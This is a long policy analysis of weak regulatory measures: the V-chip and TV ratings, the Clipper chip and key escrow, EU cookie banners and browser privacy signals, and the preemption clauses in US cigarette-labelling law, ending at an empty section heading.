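The doctrine has since weakened for sexual material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring many pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. It applied a more lenient test, under which the state did not have to prove that filters would fail. Violent material has stronger protection. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court refused to treat violent video games like sexual material, struck down California's ban on selling them to minors, and counted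 the industry's voluntary ratings against the need for a law. A ban on violent cable television would probably face the stricter test used in *Brown*. Broadcast television has traditionally had less First Amendment protection, so a late-hours rule might have survived there, but no court has ruled on one.

### What the FCC's reviews led to

In 2007 the FCC reported that the V-chip and the ratings were of limited effectiveness in protecting children from violent programmes, and that Congress could restrict the hours when such programmes aired. The bill as rewritten in 2000 would have required the FCC to write a late-hours rule within 270 days if it found the V-chip and ratings insufficiently effective. Congress had never passed that bill, so the 2007 report did not oblige the FCC to write the rule. Congress instead directed the FCC, in a law signed in December 2008, to study more advanced blocking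 tools. The FCC reported in 2009 that a market for these tools existed, but that data on how many people knew about or used them was lacking. It opened a second inquiry that October and had published no report from it by August 2011.

In 2019 Congress asked for another review, of whether the ratings matched what programmes contained. TV Tech's *FCC Unsure of TV Content Ratings Accuracy* reported that the FCC received nearly 1,800 comments but could not reach a conclusion in the 90 days allowed. The FCC recommended more openness and random checks by the industry board that oversees the ratings. The board now publishes annual reports and makes spot checks, which lead to about two changes a year.

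The latest review could produce new labels, but they would have little to do with violence. In April 2026 the FCC (2026) asked whether children's programmes with gender identity themes should carry different ratings or descriptions. In July, 47 House Republicans asked for labels on LGBTQ+ content, according to *House Republicans Urge FCC to Require Create LGBTQ+ Content Labels* (Winslow, 2026). Edward Markey, who wrote the V-chip law in the House and is now a senator, called the FCC's use of his law a "culture-war weapon" (Markey, 2026). The dispute continued into September, when *Carr Slams House Democrats Opposed to Alerting Parents to LGBTQ Content* (Hearn, 2026) reported that the FCC's chairman had attacked the plan's opponents.

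### Crowding out, capacity and entrenchment

The V-chip helped to delay stronger television rules but probably did not prevent them. The 1997 bargain took the party leaders and some of the ban's natural allies out of the fight for several years. The best argument that the bargain changed the outcome is the 19–1 committee vote for the ban two months earlier. But a nearly identical committee vote in 1995 had not produced a law, the ban lost clearly in 1999, and it failed again in 2004, after the promise made in the bargain had lost its force.

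The V-chip built some capacity for later regulation. Streaming services, which did not exist in 1996, now use the ratings voluntarily. The 2000 bill also reused the V-chip law's legal category, as capacity building should allow, by defining a "blockable" programme by reference to the chip. But that bill failed, and the government learned little about whether the tool worked. A private foundation and a university produced the most useful figures, and the FCC was still short of data a decade after the first sets went on sale. Proposals that build on the V-chip have mostly been for more labels and better blocking.

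The weak system became entrenched through industry control of the ratings. By the FCC's count, half of the 16 organisations on the monitoring board are media companies, and another four are trade associations that such companies fund. The board's latest annual report identified only 11 or 12 relevant letters from the public (the FCC's notice gives both figures). This may be because viewers are satisfied or because few know about the board. In 1998 only 12% of parents who used the ratings knew where to complain. The trade groups now argue that the FCC's power to write its own ratings lapsed in March 1998, when it approved theirs. If they are right, the FCC gave up its legal means of replacing the weak system by accepting it. There is no comparable evidence that the V-chip gave large media companies an advantage over small ones.

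## What did the failure of the Clipper chip leave behind?

The Clipper chip had even fewer users than the V-chip, and the US government gave up on it within a few years. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as a way to give the public strong encryption for telephone calls while still letting police listen in. The chip would scramble each call, and the government would hold a copy of the chip's key, an arrangement called "key escrow". Police could obtain the key with court authorisation.

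### How the chip worked and how it could be defeated

Two telephones on an encrypted call share a secret number, the "session key", which they use to scramble and unscramble what the callers say. Clipper telephones used this key with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, while those of DES, the usual commercial standard, were 56 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so Skipjack had about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES.

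Each chip also had a permanent "unit key", set at the factory. The government split its copy of this key between the Commerce Department and the Treasury, so that neither could use it alone. At the start of every call, the chip sent a 128-bit access field. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), this field contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits) that the receiving chip used to test whether the field was genuine. A "family key" common to all the chips encrypted the whole field.

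Police who tapped a call would decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number. They would give that number to the two departments, get one part of the unit key from each, and combine the parts to decrypt the session key. Anyone else who wanted to listen would have to break Skipjack.

To make callers send the field, the chips were designed not to decrypt a call until they had received a valid one. But a receiving chip did not have the other chip's unit key, so it couldn't check whether the police could recover the session key. It could check only the field's 16-bit checksum, which had just 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that this safeguard was too weak. A user could send a field that the other chip accepted but the police could not use, and the encryption still worked. The New York Times reported his finding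 on its front page.

NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, replied for the government on June 2, 1994, in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It said the designers had known that users could defeat the access field, but only with "substantial time and trouble". It quoted Blaze's estimate of a 28-minute delay, which was far too long for someone waiting to make a phone call but would matter less for email, one purpose of the computer card Blaze had tested. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid the police would probably choose a simpler method, such as a device without key escrow. That was a sensible answer to Blaze, but it conceded the larger weakness that criminals did not have to buy a chip meant to keep their calls within reach of a wiretap.

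### A voluntary standard and its few buyers

Clipper was only partly a mandate, because no law required private buyers to use it. Even federal agencies could choose something else, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The government hoped to make the chip the standard by buying it in quantity and by controlling exports. US law treated encryption as a munition, and the State Department generally refused to let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits, but products with Clipper could be exported. Export rules also affected products sold in the US, because most companies did not want to make separate versions for American and foreign customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

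AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the chip. In 1992 it announced a device that encrypted calls with DES and gave the police no access. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices. In a February 1993 briefing published by the privacy group EPIC (1993), the government planned for 9,000 at about $1,000 each. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 devices in the range, but some models did not contain the chip. Blaze writes in the caption to a photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

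Clipper was unpopular well before Blaze found the flaw. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of the 320 comments NIST received on the proposal in 1993 were favourable, and that 80% of Americans opposed the chip in a March 1994 poll. That July, the administration agreed to work on a voluntary system in which private companies would hold the keys. Opponents called this system "Clipper II" and a 1996 version "Clipper III".

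In October 1996 the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products from which a third party could recover the key. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop such products, though some kept lobbying against the policy. The administration dropped the condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports with keys of any length, with some exceptions, and no longer asked for key recovery.

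### Why did key escrow fail?

For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a Royal Holloway study, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 participants in the dispute, including officials, company representatives and campaigners. They weighed four explanations for the end of the policy and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign customers was decisive. Companies argued that nobody abroad would buy a product that the US government could unlock. An international system of key escrow might have met this objection, but the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse one in 1997, and the European Commission rejected the idea that October. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor".

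The interviewees thought the spread of cryptographic knowledge mattered less. Free encryption software such as PGP was already available, but few people could work out how to use it. Campaigners had also challenged the export rules in court, and in 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that a program's source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. McConnell recalled that the papers sent to senior officials never mentioned these cases as relevant to key escrow. But Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the rulings were the main reason the policy ended.

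The study gives little weight to Congress, where bills for and against encryption controls kept failing. That may be right for the end of the policy, which Jarvis and Martin place in 1997, but it is less convincing for the export rules. By the summer of 1999, a House bill to relax those rules had 257 co-sponsors, well over half the chamber, although two committees had rewritten it to favour controls. The administration announced its own relaxation that September. Companies had worked hard to win those members over, so it is difficult to separate pressure from Congress from pressure from industry.

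Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper, whereas none of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees thought it was decisive. The disagreement is partly about whether the chip or the wider policy of key escrow is meant. The flaw Blaze found may well have hastened the end of the chip, as he suggests, but the administration pursued other forms of key escrow for at least three more years, and fears about exports better explain the end of that wider policy. The evidence is only 11 people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier, and several of those people had reputations to protect. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, remarked that nobody had looked very closely at whether the industry's prediction about foreign buyers was true.

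### Experienced opponents and a wiretap law that lasted

The dispute produced a lot of expertise, much of it among the government's opponents. Computer companies, civil liberties groups and leading cryptographers learned to campaign together, and one of their petitions collected over 50,000 signatures when few Americans were online. By 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, had formed a coalition against export controls and compulsory key recovery. A 1997 study by a group of experts that included Blaze concluded that key recovery would make systems less secure and more expensive. Jim Dempsey, a campaigner who later helped run the organisation behind the study, said it stopped officials from claiming that they knew what they were doing and should be trusted.

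The government gained less. In 1999 President Clinton proposed a bill to provide $80 million over four years for an FBI centre that would help police deal with encryption, but nobody introduced it in that Congress. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA, having lost the public argument, may have put more money into secret ways of breaking or weakening encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described such a programme that began around 2000. The timing is consistent with their suggestion but does not show that Clipper's failure was the cause.

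Another attempt to secure police access to communications succeeded. In 1994, the year of Blaze's discovery, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps. It is still in force. Unlike Clipper, it was compulsory and went through Congress, where privacy groups won concessions. The most important was that a telephone company does not have to decrypt a customer's call unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. CALEA therefore succeeded partly because it left out the problem that Clipper was meant to solve, and the exemption gave Clipper's opponents a legal protection.

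### Britain and the EU try again

A 2016 British law went further than Clipper by letting the government secretly order a company to keep the ability to hand over its users' data. In February 2025, after receiving such an order, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users. The feature keeps the keys to a user's online storage on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the files. The US government, which had once promoted Clipper, pressed Britain to back down, and in August 2025 the US intelligence director announced that Britain had agreed.

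The Financial Times reported a new order that autumn. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, described it as limited to users in Britain. Apple began a second legal challenge in July 2026, according to the tribunal's judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reported that on November 19 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear the case in the first half of 2027.

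The notice has already taken strong encryption away from ordinary users, which Clipper never did. How well it works against criminals depends on whether they move to another service. In 1994 Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would use a code if the government held the keys. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew police had access. If they are right, a measure that is easy to avoid may still catch many people.

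The European Union has been more cautious. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law on detecting child sexual abuse material that would have covered encrypted messages. By December 1, 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about scanning other private messages. A sixth round of talks had ended without a deal on that issue, Rudl (2026) reported in October in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. A temporary law lets companies scan messages until 2028 if they choose, according to CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). The objections resemble those made to Clipper, but European legislators would worry about privacy and security even if the chip had never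 existed.

### Did the failure discredit the goal?

When a weak measure fails publicly, people may turn against the stronger goal behind it, and there are signs this happened with Clipper. Opponents attached the chip's name to each later plan. Officials replaced the term "key escrow" with "key recovery", partly because people associated the old term with the government holding the keys.

But the damage was only partial, and the failure caused only some of it. In September 1997, more than three years after Blaze's discovery, the FBI director told senators that he wanted manufacturers to be required to build key recovery into encryption products, and the House Intelligence Committee later approved a similar amendment. Most Americans opposed the chip before they heard of any flaw. Unlike limits on television, the goal itself was also unpopular, and its unpopularity probably made it easier to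 discredit.

Observers disagree about whether the defeat of key escrow was a loss. Baker thinks the NSA's warnings were correct and that the consequences of widespread unbreakable encryption are only beginning to appear. Blaze pointed out in 2011 that police had encountered encryption in just six of the previous year's 3,194 wiretaps and had still obtained the evidence in all six. This is good evidence that the fears of the 1990s had not come true by then, but Apple and Google did not announce default encryption on their phones until 2014. The figures also leave out any wiretaps police never requested because they expected to hear nothing useful. Marc Rotenberg, who co-founded EPIC, argues that weakening encryption would be far more dangerous now because much more than private email depends on it.

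Clipper built more capacity among the opponents of police access than in the government. No later access law reused its technology or its legal categories. There is little sign of crowding out among the public, who had not wanted the chip, but it may have happened inside the government. In 1992 the FBI argued for banning encryption that police could not read, and the new administration chose a voluntary chip instead. Baker recalls Vice President Al Gore saying that key escrow avoided the difficult compromises that every other option required. But no source shows that the administration would otherwise have sought a ban, or that Congress would have passed one.

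The chip also did not entrench the companies that made it. AT&T eventually sold the division that produced the telephone that used it. Companies selling encryption without key escrow gained the lasting advantage because Clipper was defeated.

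## Why have cookie banners not been replaced?

Almost everyone who browses the web in Europe has clicked on a cookie banner, whereas hardly anyone used a Clipper chip, and people have complained about the banners for years. The European Commission has twice proposed letting users set their cookie preferences once, in their browser, instead of on every site. It abandoned the 2017 proposal, and EU governments have rejected the same idea in the 2025 one.

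### How a consent rule became a banner

A cookie is a small text file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, which sends it back on later visits. Online shops use cookies to remember what is in a basket. Advertising companies place tracking cookies through many websites so they can recognise the same browser on each one and build a profile of its user.

The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive allowed cookies if websites explained their purpose and let visitors refuse them, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* (2026). A 2009 amendment required consent in advance, except for strictly necessary cookies. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) traces the change largely to a scandal over music CDs that secretly installed anti-piracy software on people's computers.

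The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes. In October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent under the GDPR, and had not counted under the older law either. The GDPR therefore changed the penalties more than the standard of consent, since fines could now reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Nouwens and colleagues think that fear of these fines best explains the rush to put up banners.

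No law specifically required cookie banners. A site that sets only necessary cookies doesn't need one, and the preamble to the 2009 amendment said that people could express consent through their browser settings. The law required consent but let each company decide how to ask for it, even though most of these companies earn more when people say yes. The rule is strict on paper, much stricter than the V-chip law, but technically weak in practice because the banners that companies chose seldom obtain the kind of consent the law describes.

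### How banners produce consent

In September 2019 Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 popular British websites that used one of five common banner suppliers. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements of European law as the researchers read it. They also used a browser plug-in to test eight banner designs on 40 people. Removing the refusal button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and adding more detailed choices to that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the website or sat at its edge made no difference.

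Forty people is a small sample, but other experiments also found that banner design affects consent. Nouwens and colleagues describe one by Utz and colleagues in which acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were already selected. With effects that large, a consent rate depends more on the banner's design than on what people think of tracking.

The 2025 study covered 254,148 websites in 31 countries, using data from August and September 2024. Two thirds of the sites had a banner. Of those banners, 88% had an accept button on the first screen and 45% had a way to refuse. Only 15% passed a minimum test, which required equally prominent accept and refuse buttons and some access to more detailed choices, none ticked in advance. The table shows some national figures as shares of the banners found.

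| Country | Regulators had issued both guidance and fines | Refusal option on first screen | Passed the minimum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Yes | 72% | 17% |
| France | Yes | 63% | 23% |
| Spain | Yes | 58% | 28% |
| Slovakia | No | 55% | 25% |
| Netherlands | Yes | 43% | 9% |
| United Kingdom | Yes | 42% | 21% |
| Bulgaria | No | 20% | 4% |
| All 31 countries | | 45% | 15% |

The British figure is higher than in 2019, but the two studies used different tests and samples, so the increase does not prove that British banners improved.

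A refusal button is also useless if the site ignores it. In a 2024 USENIX Security paper, Bouhoula and colleagues automatically checked about 97,000 websites and found that 65% of those offering a refusal option probably collected data from people who had refused. A better banner would not fix that, because someone has to inspect what the site does after the click.

### Did enforcement work?

European regulators have learned a lot from cookie banners. For example, in an experiment designed around the needs of the French data protection authority, the CNIL, Bielova and colleagues (USENIX Security 2024) showed six banner designs to 3,947 people in France. Highlighting the refusal option substantially affected what people chose, and the designs also affected the choices they made shortly afterwards on neutral banners. According to Nouwens and colleagues, European authorities have used academic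 studies of banners to decide which cases to pursue and to justify their reading of the law.

In January 2022 the CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. Google began adding a "reject all" button to its European banners that spring.

Campaigners also built the capacity to find and challenge unlawful banners. In 2021 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, used software to find them and sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies. It later filed over 400 formal complaints with national authorities. The authorities set up a joint taskforce, and in 2023 most agreed that a banner with an accept button but no refusal option on the same screen breaks the law. They still disagree about other details. For instance, the French authority treats closing a banner as a refusal, while the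 Swedish one does not.

It is less clear how much all this changed. The 2025 study's national figures, added together, show that 51% of banners had a refusal option in the 17 countries whose regulators had issued both guidance and fines, compared with 35% in the other 14. The shares that passed the minimum test were 18% and 11%. This looks like a modest success for enforcement, but Nouwens and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that guidance and fines affected compliance. Their caution is reasonable, because the Netherlands did badly despite its regulators' efforts, Slovakia did well without them, and data from a single summer cannot show whether banners improved after a fine.

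Differences between banner suppliers accounted for 18% of the variation in compliance. Consent-management companies, which sell ready-made banners, supply at least 67% of all banners. Of the 115 such companies in the study, the three largest (Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust) had more than a third of the market. A regulator that persuaded these three to change their standard designs might improve tens of thousands of websites at once, which would be much cheaper than pursuing the websites individually.

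### Browser signals with and without a law

The main alternative to the banner is a signal that the browser sends automatically to every site. An early version, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, let websites describe their privacy policies in a form that browsers could read. Microsoft built it into its browser, but it never spread widely. Nouwens and colleagues blame its complexity and the lack of regulatory pressure to adopt it.

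Do Not Track, which browsers began to offer around 2010, was much simpler. The browser sent sites a short request not to track the user. No law required sites to comply, and most did not. The group working on a common standard disbanded in 2019. California passed a law in 2013 requiring websites to disclose how they responded to the request, but they could comply by saying they ignored it.

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically very similar to Do Not Track but has legal force in California. Companies covered by the state's privacy law must treat the signal as a request not to sell or share the user's data. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations by the state that included ignoring such signals. From January 1, 2027, another California law will require browsers to offer such a signal.

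California thus moved from a weak disclosure duty to a binding signal and then to a duty on browsers. The 2013 disclosure law probably contributed little to the later steps, so this was probably not policy sequencing. The privacy act behind the binding signal grew out of a 2018 ballot initiative that legislators wanted its sponsor to withdraw. Do Not Track's more useful legacy was a technical design that lacked only legal backing.

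California's signal also restricts companies less than an EU version would. In California, a company may generally sell an adult's data until that person objects, so it has to stop selling only the data of people who turn the signal on. EU law already forbids tracking people who have not agreed, so a European "no" signal would mainly stop companies from asking for consent through banners they design themselves, which can be very effective at getting people to agree.

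### The 2017 and 2025 proposals

The Commission's 2017 proposal, the ePrivacy Regulation, would have let people give consent through their browser or device. Industry, civil society and legislators could not agree on it, and the Commission abandoned it in February 2025. Before then, the Commission also tried a voluntary "cookie pledge", which companies largely ignored.

The Commission tried again on November 19, 2025, with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. According to PPC Land (2026), a new Article 88b would have required websites to accept automated signals that gave or refused consent. Websites would have had two years to comply, and larger browser makers four years to build the signal. Article 88a listed more cookie uses that would need no consent, required a single-click way to refuse, and made sites wait six months after a refusal before asking again.

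Even if Article 88b had passed unchanged, it might have disappointed people who wanted banners gone. It exempted media companies, whose sites are among the most visited, and it depended on technical standards that nobody had written. The Capitol Forum quoted a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, who feared that delays to these standards could mean "the end of privacy signals". An adviser to newspaper publishers, who opposed the plan, did not expect it to reduce banners much either.

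### Why governments rejected the signal

The most prominent argument against Article 88b was that it would reduce businesses' revenue. A study Google commissioned from Implement Consulting Group estimated that browser-level consent would reduce consent rates by at least 60 to 65% and cost European businesses €40 to €50 billion in revenue a year. The estimates were based on what happened when Apple made iPhone apps ask permission to track people. Advertisers would have to rely more on ads matched to the page rather than to the reader, and these are less effective and harder to measure.

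noyb called these figures "completely far-fetched" and said that Google was treating the signal as a switch that would turn off all online advertising, when the Commission had said that users could still consent to particular sites and purposes. The group also put the share of people who want tracking at only 3 to 10%, depending on the study, while manipulative banners get consent from up to 90%. noyb is a campaigning organisation, but a large banner supplier, Quantcast, has itself reported consent rates above 90%. Google's estimate also helps noyb's case in one respect. If most consent would disappear once people could refuse easily, much of it was probably never the free choice that the GDPR requires.

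The legal objection is harder to dismiss. Consent has to be specific, and a single click in a browser to accept tracking on every site isn't specific. Polish business groups made this point in a joint statement published by Lewiatan (2026), an employers' organisation, and some members of EDRi shared the concern. But the Polish groups accepted that a signal might work for a general "no". A signal that could only refuse tracking would therefore avoid the problem, and would spare people who never want tracking most of the pop-ups. Advertisers would still object, mainly because they would lose the chance to ask for consent.

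Other opponents feared that the signal would give browser makers too much power. Poland's diplomats wrote in January 2026 that it could give the largest technology companies a competitive advantage. Google opposed the plan even though it makes Chrome, the most popular browser, which suggests that it expected to lose more from fewer users consenting than it would gain from controlling the settings.

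Governments also complained that the Commission had not published an impact assessment, according to a note to ambassadors from Cyprus, which was chairing the Council, the body that represents EU governments (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679, (EU) 2018/1724*, 2026). Cyprus added that the signal was the only part of the Commission's proposal meant to make things simpler for users, and asked whether governments wanted to keep it. The Council's June 18 text left the signal out. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported that the deletion followed intense lobbying, and noyb named Germany, France and Poland as countries that had asked for the deletion.

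The lobbying clearly came first, but it is difficult to say how much it mattered. noyb itself only presumes that the lobbying explains those countries' position. Many governments had raised the lack of an impact assessment throughout the negotiations, on many issues besides cookies. But most of them were willing, without such an assessment, to widen the list of cookies that need no consent, so its absence cannot be the whole explanation.

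### Where the talks stand

Governments could not agree on the rest of the package in June. Germany and seven other countries asked for more time (AAVIT, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council settled its position on October 21 (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). It rejected both of the Commission's new articles and kept the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive. Sites would not need consent for six purposes, including measuring ads matched to the page. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

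Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against this position. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany wanted an impact assessment first and thought three months was long enough to wait. He expected the Council's plan to remove some banners but also to make some tracking easier.

The European Parliament could still restore the signal. In September a coalition of 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics asked legislators to keep and strengthen Article 88b, according to MLex's *Privacy, consumer groups call for end to cookie banners* (2026). EDRi joined the coalition, although in March it had wanted any such signal to stay in the ePrivacy Directive, with stricter conditions (EDRi, 2026).

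Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, quoted the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as saying she would accept no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, called for a real deregulation agenda. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through, and Parliament does not expect to have a position until February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that, so as of December 2026 the Commission's proposal has not changed the banner's legal basis.

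### What keeps the banner in place

Entrenchment explains the banner's survival better than crowding out does. Advertisers and publishers would have opposed limits on tracking anyway, but the banner gave them another reason to resist change, because it lets them obtain legal permission from most visitors. A replacement that recorded people's wishes more accurately would cost them money because fewer visitors would consent. Consent-management companies also have an interest in keeping the banner, although most of the opposition on record comes from advertisers, publishers and technology companies.

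There is little sign that banners made the public complacent. People see them every day and dislike them, which helped put reform on the agenda twice. But people can be annoyed by pop-ups without demanding less tracking, and governments can respond to that annoyance by letting companies do more without asking for consent, as some of the exemptions on the Council's list do.

Banners have also harmed the reputation of the laws behind them. Nouwens and colleagues observe that people associate the ePrivacy Directive and the GDPR so strongly with banners that they often forget the laws' much wider aims. Nouwens and colleagues also note that critics accuse even regulators of focusing more on banner design than on the tracking behind the banners. This crowding out is subtler than the public reassurance Edelman described, because it uses up regulators' attention.

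The consent rule built more regulatory capacity than the V-chip or the Clipper chip did. It produced court rulings, tested banner designs, automated ways of finding violations, and authorities experienced in imposing large fines. So far, the authorities have used this capacity mostly to enforce the existing rule. The Council's text builds on the directive's legal categories, as one would expect from capacity building, but mainly to widen the exceptions to consent.

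## When does a weak labelling law block stronger laws?

A weak labelling law can block stronger ones if it also forbids other authorities to require more. The US Congress has passed laws of this kind for cigarettes, commercial email and genetically modified food. An industry covered by such a law may not need to lobby against stronger proposals, as advertisers and publishers have had to do each time someone proposed replacing the cookie banner.

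Preemption in the US rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009) explains that courts start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. Congress can overcome this presumption by including a clause that bars state laws, which is called express preemption. Without such a clause, judges may still find state law preempted if the federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for it, if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law would obstruct Congress's goals.

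The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states can require employers to pay more. Some proposals to preempt state AI laws would create ceilings, which states could not exceed. Congress can also forbid a federal agency to act, either permanently or for a fixed period. This can stop a stronger rule as effectively as preemption, which applies only to state and local laws. The cigarette law of 1965 restrained both the states and a federal agency.

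### Half of the FTC's cigarette rule

In 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that smoking was a serious enough hazard to call for action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, responded with a rule that would have required every pack and advertisement, from January 1, 1965, to disclose that smoking is "dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Several states, including New York, also began to act.

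The FTC postponed its rule for six months at Congress's request, and in July 1965 Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. The Act required packs to carry the words "CAUTION: CIGARETTE SMOKING MAY BE HAZARDOUS TO YOUR HEALTH", which mentioned neither cancer nor death. It did not require a warning in advertisements, and one clause barred anyone from requiring one as long as the packs bore the correct label. Another clause barred anyone from requiring additional health statements on the pack. Both clauses bound federal agencies as well as the states. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court observed that Congress had in effect adopted half of the FTC's rule.

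The clause on advertising expired in mid-1969, while the one on packs had no time limit. As the date approached, the FTC revived its plan to require warnings in advertisements, the broadcasting regulator (the FCC) considered banning cigarette commercials, and states prepared their own measures. Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969. It changed the warning on packs from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous" and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, which went further than the FTC's original rule.

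The industry gained from the 1969 Act too. Congress stopped the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements for another two years, until mid-1971. It also replaced the temporary bar on the states with a permanent and much broader one, which forbade them to impose any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. In 1972 the major manufacturers agreed, under FTC orders, to put the pack warning in their advertisements, about seven years after the original rule would have required one. Congress strengthened the text again in 1984, when it prescribed four warnings for packs and print advertisements. Moore's *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965* lists them, including one that named lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema.

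### What smokers and states could still do

Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued three cigarette manufacturers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the following year. The companies argued that the federal labelling laws protected them from liability for anything they had done after 1965. The Supreme Court rejected this argument for the 1965 Act, which it read as stopping only legislatures and agencies from prescribing warnings. But four justices thought the phrase "requirement or prohibition" in the 1969 Act included awards of damages, because making a company pay compensation is also a way of controlling its conduct.

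Smokers could therefore no longer argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried clearer warnings, or that the advertising had played down the official warning. They could still sue over false statements of fact, broken promises, conspiracy to hide the evidence, and careless testing or research. Three other justices would have allowed all the claims and two would have allowed none, so companies and smokers had good reason to be unsure what the clause meant until the Court ruled.

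In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the Court held that the clause also blocked a Massachusetts ban on outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of a playground or school. States could still forbid sales to minors and smoking in public places, because those rules did not concern advertising. In 2008 the Court ruled 5–4 that smokers could sue over the marketing of "light" cigarettes under a state law against deceptive trade practices.

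Congress loosened both prohibitions in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The Act let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require different or additional statements on packs, which no agency had been able to do since 1965. It also let states restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, though not its content. Finally, it listed nine blunter warnings, such as "Smoking can kill you", and required the FDA to combine them with colour pictures on the top half of the front and back of every pack.

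Seventeen years later, American cigarette packs still don't have to carry the pictures. *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (Willett, 2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in New Orleans, recounts the litigation. The FDA issued its first rule in 2011 to reduce smoking. Another appeals court struck it down the next year on free-speech grounds because the FDA had not shown that the pictures would do so. In 2020 the FDA issued a second rule, intended only to improve public understanding of the risks. The New Orleans court rejected a free-speech challenge to that rule in 2024.

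But the FDA had kept only two of the Act's nine warnings and written nine of its own, making eleven. In August 2026 Willett and two other judges upheld an order postponing the rule, reasoning that Congress had probably meant its list of nine to be complete. A court in Georgia had struck down the rule in 2025, finding that the FDA had withheld important data during the public consultation. That decision is on appeal.

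The cigarette industry had protection beyond the preemption clauses of 1965 and 1969, since preemption did not cause these delays. Congress had removed the bar on the FDA, but its detailed list of warnings then limited what the agency could do. Such a list leaves less to argue about in court if the agency uses the exact warnings unchanged, but improving the wording may require another Act.

### Did the 1965 Act help or hinder?

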